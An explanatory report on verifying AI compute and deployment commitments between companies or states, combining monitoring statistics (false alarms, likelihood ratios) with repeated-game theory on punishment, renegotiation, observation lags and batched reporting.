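# Verifying AI compute and deployment commitments under imperfect, delayed observation

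## What is promised, what can be seen, and how a monitor errs

Verifying an AI commitment means checking whether a company or state is keeping a promise to limit its use of AI computing power or to report that use honestly. The verifier is the party that checks, and the operator is the party that runs the chips or models. "Compute" means the calculation that specialised AI chips perform, mostly in data centres with thousands of them. Operators use it mainly for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Proposed rules often target compute because it needs buildings, electricity and expensive hardware, which an outsider can count or measure. But counting the chips does not show what they are computing, and the evidence about that is partial, noisy and often late. Working out whether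 a promise can hold on such evidence takes statistics and game theory as much as engineering.

Verifying AI commitments became a practical question in 2026. On 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It starts with outside evaluators working permanently inside each company and ends with global coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. Researchers had been drafting terms for a US–China agreement since at least November 2025. Officials and researchers disagree about whether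 anyone could verify such a deal. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," said David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack, Trager and colleagues had concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

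### Five kinds of promise

The most familiar promise is a ceiling on the size of any single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling units and detect its heat, and electricity grid data give a rough figure for its power use and so for its total operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cautions that energy measurements this coarse may reveal only large violations. A total also does not show how the operations were divided,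 since one forbidden run and a hundred permitted ones can add up to the same figure. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, reach 10^24 in about 29 days. Ten thousand reach it in about three, so a quarterly inspection could easily come after the model was finished.

A cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research is harder to observe. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable. Almost any split is compatible with the same monthly electricity total, so the proposal relies on auditors with extensive access inside the companies. A developer could still get around the cap by having an outside customer generate training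 data on compute that counts as customer service and then buying the data, so the proposal also bars companies from buying AI-generated data. Safety research and capability research overlap so much that the proposal requires companies to publish their safety research instead of having auditors separate the two. A company that did capability research under the safety heading would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its rivals. The share is also an average over some accounting period, so a company that exceeds the cap early in a quarter can say it will make up the difference later, and the breach becomes definite only when the quarter closes.

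Some proposals go further and let the operator run only declared workloads, meaning jobs whose type, size and hardware it has reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier two tasks, to confirm that declared jobs are what the operator says they are and to confirm that no large undeclared job is running in any data centre, known or secret. For known data centres the main tool is compute accounting, which means checking whether the declared jobs add up to the capacity of the declared chips. Suppose 10,000 chips are available for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared jobs account for 6.9 million. The missing 4% might be idle time and broken machines, or a secret job occupying about 400 chips all month. Compute accounting cannot detect jobs on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

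The delay before a verdict depends on how the verifier samples. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, devices on the data centre's network cables send the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching records for examination in a sealed environment. The fingerprints commit the operator to its records immediately, so it cannot change them later without detection, but the verifier cannot reach a verdict until the records are examined.

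An operator can also promise to wait before using or releasing a model. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, and a similar rule could delay public release. Anyone can see when a product comes out, but the date its training ended is in internal records, and the company's own use of the model before release may leave no public trace. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. It finds that a longer lag makes breaking a pacing arrangement more attractive, because the firm that breaks it builds a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Unless it comes with inspection inside the company, a rule that postpones release therefore also postpones when rivals learn what capabilities the company has.

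The last kind of promise is to be honest about which model is in use. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives the example of a claim that certain chips are running a specific model that has passed agreed evaluations. If the model is offered as a public service, an outsider who has reference answers from the approved model can send questions and compare the replies within minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware or from one run to the next. Outsiders can't send questions to a model that only the company's own staff use, so the verifier again depends on auditors or on records examined afterwards.

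An inspector standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Baker and colleagues list possible ways to verify compliance: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for quantities such as power, and human sources, namely whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The human sources need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical tools. Wasil and colleagues say that any combination of these methods should be very likely to detect a violation and should give warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

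### False alarms and missed violations

Whatever the instrument, a verifier must decide from its readings whether to raise an alarm. An alarm while the operator is complying is a false alarm, and silence during a violation is a missed violation. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test raises an alarm against a complying operator. It means little without a time period, since a test with a 5% rate per month will produce false alarms far more often than one with a 5% rate per year. The detection probability is the probability that the test raises an alarm during a violation. For a given instrument, raising the detection probability usually raises the false-alarm rate too. If the verifier lowers its threshold for investigating a data centre from 10% of compute unexplained to 2%, it will catch smaller secret jobs but also investigate more operators whose machines merely broke down.

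Rates that look good can still produce mostly wrong accusations. Suppose a verifier watches 100 sites for ten months, or 1,000 site-months, and that 1% of these contain a violation. The test detects 90% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 5% per site-month. On average the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliance | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

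Of roughly 58 alarms, 9 are correct, or about 15%. Compliant site-months outnumber noncompliant ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are true detections.

The likelihood ratio gives the same number more quickly. It measures how many times more probable a signal is under violation than under compliance, and for this alarm it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is again about 15%. Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%. Adding a second test could also help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, two alarms together would put the probability of a violation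 at about 77%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because an unusual but legal job might upset a power reading and a network reading at the same time.

The 1% violation rate used here is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate under an AI agreement. The rate would also depend on the monitoring, because operators who expect to get caught have less reason to cheat. If a test deters more violations, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

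An alarm does not identify its own cause. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that a record that fails to match its fingerprint may point to cheating, but that the mismatch can also come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or a misjudgement by the checking software. The threat of detection deters much less if operators can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation. The draft proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, under which the operator discloses more and more until the parties can settle on either error or malice. It leaves the design of that procedure as an open question.

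### Why a promise might hold at all

Rival states have no court above them that could reliably force either to keep an AI agreement. What might hold them to it is the prospect of dealing with each other again, and game theorists study this with the repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice over and over and can react to what they saw earlier. The standard building block is the prisoner's dilemma. Here two developers each choose every period whether to pace, by keeping to the agreed limits, or to race. The numbers are illustrative payoffs, with developer A's first:

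| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other doesn't race, 1 rather than 0 if it does), so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Repetition changes this if the developers care enough about the future. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Suppose both developers follow a trigger strategy, which means they cooperate until a specified signal appears and then punish. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, they punish by racing forever. Pacing forever is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A developer that races now gets 5 this period and 1 in every later one, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. So if each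 side sees immediately and without error what the other did, cooperation needs only moderate patience, and the punishment is never carried out because nobody cheats.

Delay weakens the threat of punishment. If the rival learns of the racing only after six periods, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ⁶ ≥ 1/2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.89. The model also assumes that cheating leaves the later game unchanged, but a developer that used the six periods to build a lasting lead might have little to fear from a rival that started racing afterwards.

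Who sees the signal also matters. Under public monitoring, all parties see the same signal, such as an auditor's published finding, so each knows when punishment should begin and knows that the others know too. Monitoring is private when each party has its own signal, such as intelligence it will not share. A developer that reacts to private evidence of cheating may then appear to an innocent rival to have broken the agreement itself.

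Even when two developers fully comply and see the same signal, false alarms can end their cooperation. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per month, a grim trigger would do so after 20 months on average. Ignoring alarms would not solve the problem, because a developer that expects no response has the same incentive to race as in a one-shot game. The parties therefore have to respond to some alarms that are probably false, and they must decide how severely and for how long.

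## Punishing on noisy signals

The theory of how to respond to alarms that may be false grew out of the study of cartels. Cartel members agree to limit output to keep the price high, but each could earn more by secretly selling more than its share. No court will enforce the agreement, and no member can see what the others produce. They can all see the market price, but it may be low because a member cheated or only because customers bought less that week. A pacing agreement has the same problem, with compute in place of output and a monitor's readings in place of the price.

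### Price wars without cheating

The standard model comes from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In it, firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of the monopoly output. When the price drops below it, all the firms produce for a fixed number of periods what they would without an agreement, then resume cooperating. A firm that overproduces earns more today, but it also makes a low price more likely, and therefore a period of low profits for every firm. The agreement holds when the expected loss from that added risk cancels the gain from producing a little more.

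If the agreement holds, "no firm ever defects from the cartel", as Green and Porter put it, and all the firms know this. Demand is random, though, so the price still falls below the trigger now and then, and each time the firms punish each other over a false alarm. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly price reports, a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and price wars that last ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another.

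The firms fight the price war even though they know nobody provoked it. Once the others have returned to competitive output, a firm that holds back alone only loses money. And if the firms routinely ignored low prices, nothing would deter overproduction. The punishment is meant to make cheating unattractive in the periods when the firms cooperate, not to respond to anything a firm did in the past.

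In this model, price wars are part of how a stable cartel works, though economists had often read them as evidence that a cartel was falling apart. Porter and others later tested the idea against the records of real cartels. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that suspended its limits from time to time could be working as intended.

Green and Porter concede that their assumptions are restrictive. They assume that every firm sees the same price and that firms choose only their output, so firms cannot punish one suspect without punishing the rest. They also assume that the industry is stable over time. Stability is probably the hardest assumption to make for AI, where the value of a few months' lead could change a lot from one year to the next.

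### What false alarms cost

The loss from punishment is easy to calculate for two parties that both see the same alarm. In each period, a party gets c if both comply. A party that cheats gets an extra g in that period. During punishment, both get 0. An alarm occurs with probability p if both comply (the false-alarm rate) and with probability q if one cheats (the detection probability). The likelihood ratio is L = q/p. The alarm does not show which party cheated.

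Let v be the average value per period of the agreement to a party that complies, with later periods discounted by δ. In such an average, the current period has weight 1 − δ and everything after it has weight δ. Let x be the amount by which an alarm lowers the average value of the future. Then

v = (1 − δ)c + δ(v − px).

Cheating once adds (1 − δ)g to a party's average. It also raises the chance of an alarm from p to q, which costs δ(q − p)x. Compliance is therefore at least as good as cheating if

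δ(q − p)x ≥ (1 − δ)g.

Since innocent parties will suffer the punishment too, they should choose the smallest x that still deters:

x = (1 − δ)g / [δ(q − p)].

Putting this into the equation for v gives

v = c − pg/(q − p) = c − g/(L − 1),

where the last step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by p.

The discount factor cancels out because more patient parties need a punishment that destroys less of the future, but they also care more about the part it destroys. In his MIT lecture notes *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the same formula for a partnership between two people who may shirk, and shows that no scheme in which both parties always act alike can do better.

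Suppose c = 1, g = 0.5, and a party gets −0.5 if it paces while its rival races. (These are Wolitzky's payoffs divided by two.) Test A has a false-alarm rate of 5% per period and a detection probability of 50%. Test B has a higher threshold for raising an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is only 1%, but its detection probability is 20%.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 20 |
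| Average value of the agreement | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| Share of future value an alarm must destroy, δ = 0.9 | 13% | 30% |
| Periods of punishment needed, δ = 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of future value an alarm must destroy, δ = 0.7 | 50% | 116% |
| Lowest discount factor at which the test can deter | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Test B misses four out of five violations in any one period, but the agreement is worth more with it than with test A because it so rarely triggers a punishment by mistake. Each punishment has to be harsher to make up for the violations that go unnoticed. With a discount factor of 0.9, punishments can be made harsh enough. With 0.7, the punishment after an alarm from test B would have to destroy 116% of the agreement's remaining value, and even permanent punishment destroys only 100%. Test B therefore can't deter violations at 0.7, while test A still can with two periods of punishment.

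So the likelihood ratio determines how much value the parties lose to false alarms, and their patience determines which tests they can use. Two tests with the same likelihood ratio can require very different amounts of patience. If test A caught every violation and still had a 5% false-alarm rate, its likelihood ratio would be 20, the same as test B's, and the agreement would again be worth 0.974. But it would work for any discount factor above about 0.35, compared with 0.73 for test B. However patient the parties are, L has to exceed 1 + g/c, which is 1.5 here, or they lose more to false alarms than the agreement is worth.

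The values in the table assume that the parties can set the length of the punishment exactly. At δ = 0.9 the exact lengths are about 1.3 and 3.4 periods, and rounding them up to 2 and 4 lowers the values to 0.921 and 0.970. The parties lose much more under a grim trigger, which never ends the punishment. Under test A, it is worth 0.69 at δ = 0.9 and only 0.17 at δ = 0.99, because a patient party gives great weight to the long stretch of racing that follows the first false alarm. Monitoring errors also mean that the parties must be more patient for an agreement to hold at all. In the pacing game with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, the required discount factor is 1/2 under perfect monitoring, about 0.71 under test A and 0.85 under test B.

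The parties can also reduce the loss from punishment by promising less. Green and Porter report that the most profitable cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer or shorter. Suppose a looser compute limit lowered c from 1 to 0.98 and the gain from cheating from 0.5 to 0.2. By the formula, the agreement would then be worth 0.958 under test A, compared with 0.944 under the tighter limit.

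### Choosing the trigger and the punishment

Tests A and B could be the same instrument with its alarm threshold set at two different levels, so the parties have to choose the trigger as well as the response. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for finding the best combination. The method is to find a "self-generating" set of payoffs, which avoids writing out a full plan for every possible sequence of signals. A set is self-generating if the parties can reach each payoff in it through some choice of actions today and promises of future payoffs that are also in the set. The parties can sustain any payoff in such a set. The method rules out empty threats, since a punishment counts only if the parties would carry it out when the time came.

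They also found that the best agreements tend to jump between extremes, which economists call the "bang-bang" property. The same three economists had already studied this for cartels in 1986, where firms that all act alike need only two modes of behaviour, the best equilibrium and the worst one. A blog post, *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), quotes Pearce's later explanation that milder punishments would have to be triggered by a wider range of prices to deter as well, and a wider range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. It is usually better to punish severely, but only in response to the strongest signals of cheating. Sufficiently patient parties should therefore prefer test B to test A.

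The bang-bang result is consistent with the advice to use the lightest punishment that deters. The advice limits the total expected loss to what deterrence requires, and the result concerns how to deliver that loss. When a test has only two outcomes, the parties can deliver it in more than one way. Under test A at δ = 0.9, they could end the agreement permanently after 13% of alarms, chosen by a public lottery, and ignore the rest. Wolitzky calls this a tolerant grim trigger and notes that a punishment of fixed length works equally well. Governments would presumably find the fixed punishment easier to accept than a lottery.

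A harder problem in practice is that nobody knows exactly how patient the other side is. The lightest punishment that works for a discount factor of 0.9 will fail if the true figure is 0.8, where test B needs six periods instead of four. Some rules work across a range of discount factors. Four periods of punishment under test B deter any party with a discount factor of about 0.85 or more, and reduce very patient parties' average payoff fairly little, from 0.974 to about 0.96. Hörner, Solan and Takahashi (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, studied agreements that have to work for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. They found that with noisy public signals and no public lottery, such agreements generally cannot require the parties to randomise their actions, except where the parties are already doing what they would do in a one-shot game. A plain rule such as "pace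 until an alarm, then race for four periods" involves no randomising, so this restriction does not rule it out.

### When an alarm points to someone

Green and Porter's firms share a single price, so a low price is equally strong evidence against each of them and the only available punishment hurts everyone, which causes much of the loss. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that close to full cooperation becomes possible again if the signals can be used to distinguish one party's cheating from another's. For a two-party agreement, their central condition is that cheating by one party must change the probabilities of the public signals in a different way from cheating by the other. If that holds, sufficiently patient parties can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. Results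 of this kind are called folk theorems.

An alarm that either sounds or doesn't cannot meet the condition because it provides only two possible signals. According to Wolitzky's notes, at least three are needed when two parties, A and B, each choose between complying and cheating. Three would be enough if they were "no alarm", "an alarm about A" and "an alarm about B". Cheating by A only has to change the odds of these signals in a different way from cheating by B, so no signal has to identify a cheater with certainty.

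Fines are an example of how this saves value. Suppose each party has its own copy of test A and pays the other a fine of g/(q − p), or about 1.11, whenever its own alarm sounds. Cheating gains 0.5 but raises the chance of the fine by 45 percentage points, for an expected cost of 0.5, so there is no net gain. A party that complies still pays the fine in 5% of periods, which costs it 0.056 per period on average. False alarms cost the same when both parties had to suffer the punishment, but now the other party receives the money. Over the long run, each party collects as much as it pays, so the agreement is worth the full 1 to both.

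A party might refuse to pay a fine. Suppose the fine is due at the end of the period and refusing ends the agreement for good. With test B, the fine is 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63. At a discount factor of 0.7, paying it costs 0.3 × 2.63 = 0.79, but the agreement's future is worth only 0.7, so the party would refuse. With test A, paying the fine costs 0.33, so the party pays. Fines remove the waste, but which tests the parties can use still depends on how patient they are.

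Rival states may not want to pay each other in cash. Instead, the accused party could keep to its limits for a while as the other exceeds them. This is an inefficient form of compensation, since in the example the accused loses 1.5 a period and the other gains only 0.5. The overall loss still vanishes as the parties become very patient. Wolitzky explains that patient parties need only a small change in their prospects after each signal. If they aim slightly below the best possible outcome, they can trade small gains and losses at close to one for one. When the signals barely distinguish the parties, however, the changes have to be much larger, and the result holds only for discount factors very close to 1.

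The same idea works in Green and Porter's setting. In *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Demougin and Fishman gave the firms different products, so that the market produces several prices rather than one, and let them make side payments that add up to zero. Under a technical assumption, the firms can then reach the efficient outcome.

Many of the signals in an AI agreement would identify a specific party. If the declared jobs at a known data centre don't account for its chips, the alarm concerns that operator, and the agreement could shift part of the operator's compute allowance to its rivals for a few months. Signs of a secret data centre might not identify the owner. Even well-attributed alarms can be unfair if the error rates differ. If the monitor uses test A on one party and test B on the other, and sets each fine just high enough to deter cheating,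 the party under test A will pay about 0.03 more per period than it receives, even though neither has ever cheated. That party would probably demand compensation or a better test before signing.

### When the parties see different alarms

Under private monitoring, the parties may disagree about whether there was an alarm. Suppose each side runs test A on the other in secret and the errors are independent. If both comply, there is a 9.75% chance per period that at least one side sees an alarm, but only a 0.25% chance that both do. In about 97% of the periods with an alarm, only one side sees it.

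Private alarms remove what made Green and Porter's price wars credible. When an alarm is public, each party knows that its rival is about to race, so it has no reason to hold back during the punishment. When the alarm is private, the rival doesn't know about it and will keep pacing. The party that saw the alarm also has good reason to think it was false, since in equilibrium nobody cheats. It would often do better to say nothing and keep cooperating. But if both sides reason this way, neither has to fear being punished for cheating.

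Private monitoring also makes the mathematics much harder. When signals are public, the parties can treat the agreement after any series of alarms as a new one that starts from a point they all know. They lack this common starting point when signals are private because, as Wolitzky points out, they inevitably have different information.

Cooperation can survive if the parties' private signals nearly always agree. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, proved a version of the folk theorem for monitoring that is private but almost public. They use strategies with bounded memory, in which each party's actions depend only on recent history, so a disagreement over a signal eventually stops mattering.

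Communication between the parties also helps. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems for parties that monitor privately but can publicly report what they have seen. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies these ideas to a promise much like honest reporting of compute. In its model, firms agree to tell one another about security breaches, but each would rather conceal its own, and nobody can check directly whether a firm has disclosed everything. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain full disclosure if a rating system publishes an imperfect assessment of each firm's reports. A platform where the firms report their private beliefs about one another can replace the rating system.

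The parties have to report honestly, which is a particular concern when there are only two. A state that receives a fine whenever it accuses its rival has an incentive to make false accusations. An agreement can remove this incentive by ensuring that no party's payoff depends on what it reports, for example by sending the fine to a third party. If there are three or more members, the fine can go to another member and the group loses nothing overall, but with only two the money has to leave the agreement. A joint verifier also avoids the problem, because its published findings give everyone the same signal from the start.

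In theory, parties can coordinate punishments without any communication, by using their actions as a code. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), which studies statistical tests as triggers for punishment, describes a 2022 proof of this by Takuo Sugaya that relies on long review phases. It is hard to imagine two governments relying on such a code when they could set up a shared inspectorate.

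### Calling off the punishment

All of these schemes depend on the parties carrying out the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that they would if it hurt both of them. After a violation, the injured party could propose that they overlook it and go back to cooperating, and both would be better off. If each side expects this, the threat deters nobody. The objection is stronger when signals are noisy. In Green and Porter's model, the parties know that the alarm was false, so they have no grievance against each other.

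Green and Porter argue that firms don't disregard a low price because cooperation would unravel if they did. This explains why firms would all regret making a habit of forgiveness, but not what stops them from forgiving just once when they can agree to do so together. Farrell and Maskin argue that parties who believe cooperation is possible will not give it up just because they once said they would.

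Their solution is a punishment that the punisher would rather continue. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both parties like less than another situation the same agreement could lead to. In the example, the party that cheated has to pace while the other races. The cheater gets −0.5, or 0 if it refuses and races as well, both less than the 1 it had before. The other party gets 1.5, so it has no wish to stop early. If the cheater refuses, its punishment starts again. With perfect observation and a discount factor of 0.9, one period of punishment is enough to deter cheating, because cheating and then accepting the punishment gives an average of 0.915, compared with 1 for complying.

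Farrell and Maskin assume that the parties can see exactly what each of them did, but the approach carries over to noisy signals when the signals reveal enough about who deviated. In *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007) found conditions under which patient parties can achieve the best possible outcome exactly, with no loss from false alarms. In the equilibria they describe, no signal leads to a future that could be improved for one party without making another worse off, so the parties can never unanimously agree to switch to a different one. Attribution thus allows a penalty that moves value from one party to the other, which wastes little and gives the recipient a reason to insist on it.

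Economists still disagree about how to model renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin also define a stricter standard, which compares an agreement with other credible agreements the parties might have made, but acknowledge that no agreement meets it in some games. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* instead models the parties' proposals directly and finds that renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist.

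When an alarm doesn't show who cheated, mutual punishment may be the only option, and the objection still mostly applies. The parties could make the punishment harder to call off, for instance by having the limits lapse automatically after an alarm and requiring every party's consent to restore them early. Short punishments may also be more credible than long ones. If the limits lapse for two months and a new deal takes three months to negotiate, the punishment will be over before the parties can agree to end it early.

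## Signals that arrive late

The tests considered so far raise an alarm in the same period as the conduct that caused it. Evidence about compute often takes longer to arrive, because inspectors may visit only once a quarter and sealed records must wait to be examined. The observation lag is the time between an action and the other side learning of it. A lag imposed by circumstances mostly helps a cheater. A verifier can also create a lag on purpose by collecting several months of readings and releasing them together. This batching can help the parties cooperate, because they punish each other over false alarms less often.

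### How long a lag an agreement can survive

Suppose a verifier detects every violation with certainty, but k months late. If k is 0, the other party learns of the cheating at the end of the month and can respond in the next one. With a lag of k, a party that starts cheating gets c + g in each of k + 1 months. After that both sides race for good, and it gets 0. Its average payoff is (1 − δ^(k+1))(c + g), compared with c for complying, so the agreement holds if

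δ^(k+1) ≥ g/(c + g).

With the payoffs used for tests A and B (c = 1 and g = 0.5), the right-hand side is 1/3. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, δ^10 is 0.349 and δ^11 is 0.314, so the longest tolerable lag is 9 months. A bigger temptation shortens it a lot:

| Monthly discount factor | Longest lag if g = 0.5 | Longest lag if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 months | 0 months |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 2 months |
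| 0.95 | 20 months | 6 months |
| 0.99 | 108 months | 39 months |

The agreement tolerates less delay than this if secret racing builds a lasting lead.

### When nobody knows how late a signal will be

Real lags vary, and a party may not know whether the other side has received its evidence yet. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that cooperation can survive this too. Its main method is to have the parties delay their responses until everyone has the evidence. If no signal takes more than two months, the parties can divide the calendar into three "threads". What they do in April depends only on January and earlier months of the same thread (October, July and so on). In the same way, May depends on February, and June on March. Everyone has the evidence about January by April, so each thread works like an ordinary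 repeated game without a lag.

Threads require more patience, because three months now pass between one move in a thread and the next. With a maximum lag of K months, the discount factor within a thread is δ^(K+1). When detection is certain, this gives the same limit as before, 9 months at a discount factor of 0.9. The limit is shorter for noisy tests. At the same discount factor, test A can still deter cheating within threads if the lag is at most four months, and test B only if it is at most one. The threads are meant to prove that cooperation is possible, and a practical agreement could do better, because an alarm about January affects only every third month and much of the threat goes unused.

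Lags are harder to handle when they have no upper limit or when a signal may never arrive. The parties can then space the threads widely enough that everyone has probably received the evidence, and ignore anything that comes later. For two parties that cannot communicate, Fudenberg and colleagues proved a folk theorem that requires signals to be almost perfectly accurate when they arrive and to have only a small chance of never arriving. They do not know whether it extends to three or more parties.

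If the parties can talk, the theorem allows noisy signals and any number of parties. Each party announces what it has received or that it has received nothing. If the announcements conflict, or if nobody has received anything, the parties permanently stop cooperating in that thread. This deters lying because a party that invents a reading will probably contradict someone who has the real one. But it works only if a party with no signal can be fairly confident that somebody else has one. If signals tend to be late for everyone at once, a party with nothing to report would rather invent a good reading than end cooperation in that thread. The theorem also requires that cheating by different parties leave different traces in the signals, and that messages travel quickly or arrive within a known time. A joint verifier that publishes its findings would again avoid the reporting problem.

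Two of the model's assumptions may not hold in the AI case. The first is that lags are random and do not depend on what the parties do, but an operator that had cheated might stall the inspectors. The second is that each signal carries the date of the conduct it concerns. A log of network fingerprints would supply such dates, but the discovery of a forbidden model of unknown age would not. The theorems also apply only to sufficiently patient parties. If the parties had to leave a year between moves in a thread, the lowest discount factor at which test A could deter cheating would rise from 0.54 to 0.95. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a random lag in a model of two AI firms deciding when to stop.

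### Reporting in batches

When detection is certain, a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and faster reports all make punishment a stronger deterrent. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that when signals are noisy, a lower interest rate still helps, but if the rate is already low, shorter periods and faster reports can make cooperation harder.

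To see why, suppose the verifier runs its monthly test as before but tells nobody the results until T months have passed. The parties punish only if all T months produced an alarm. If both comply, this happens with probability p^T. If one cheats in a single month, the probability is qp^(T−1). Let x again be the amount by which the punishment lowers the average value of the future. At the start of a block,

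v = (1 − δ^T)c + δ^T(v − p^T x).

Cheating is most tempting in the first month, when the punishment is furthest away. To deter it, the parties need

δ^T (q − p)p^(T−1) x ≥ (1 − δ)g.

Taking the smallest x that satisfies this and putting it into the equation for v gives

v = c − [g/(L − 1)] / (1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)).

With immediate reports, the loss was g/(L − 1). For patient parties, the sum in the new formula is close to T, so batching divides the loss by about T. The loss falls because the same punishment deters cheating in every month of the block, whereas immediate reports require a separate risk of punishment each month. The scheme also deters cheating in several months, because each additional violation multiplies the chance of a full set of alarms by L.

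For test A with T = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss falls from 0.056 to 0.028. Innocent parties suffer a punishment once every 800 months on average instead of once every 20, but each punishment has to last about 26 months instead of little more than one, which destroys about 23% of the agreement's remaining value. At a discount factor of 0.9, a punishment would have to destroy 283% of that value, so no punishment is severe enough. Two-month batches need a discount factor of at least 0.96, and three-month batches need 0.998. The requirement rises quickly because each extra month makes a full set of alarms 20 times less likely, and the punishment has to grow to match.

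The verifier must also keep the results secret until the block ends. If a party learned that the first month had produced no alarm, it could cheat for the rest of the block without risk. An operator that can work out its own readings, perhaps because it owns the power meter, would therefore defeat the scheme.

Even when the secrecy holds, the chance that a single month of cheating leads to punishment falls from 50% to 2.5%. In theory the harsher penalty makes up for this. But if one month is enough to finish a forbidden training run, deterrence may be the wrong goal to optimise, because the other side also needs time to respond. The verifier could not warn the other side early without revealing the reading.

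A lag that nobody chose can reduce the loss from noisy signals in the same way. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) studies a firm that sells to a series of customers, who learn the quality of each product only later. If the lag is always N periods and the firm is patient enough, its loss from noisy signals is the immediate loss divided by 1 + δ + … + δ^N, the same formula as for a batch of N + 1 periods. The firm has to choose its effort several times before customers learn the quality of the first product, so one threat again applies to several decisions.

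Delay helps cheaters by postponing their punishment, but it also makes false punishment of honest parties less frequent. Which effect is larger depends on how patient the parties are and how noisy the signals are. If detection is perfect, there are no false alarms to reduce, so delay only helps cheaters.

Unpredictable delay is worse than steady delay. Obara and Bhaskar compare a fixed lag of one period with a lag that is equally likely to be zero or two periods. The average lag is the same, but the loss depends on the expected wait until the first signal of any kind, which tends to be shorter when the lag is random. With test A's error rates, g = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, their formulas give a loss of 0.028 for the fixed lag and 0.032 for the random one. However, their model has only one long-lived player, and its customers cannot build up a lead over the firm.

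### Why watching more closely can backfire

The effect of shortening the period between decisions depends on the kind of signal. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007) compares three kinds. Pearce and his co-authors had already worked out the first two, in which signals are sudden events.

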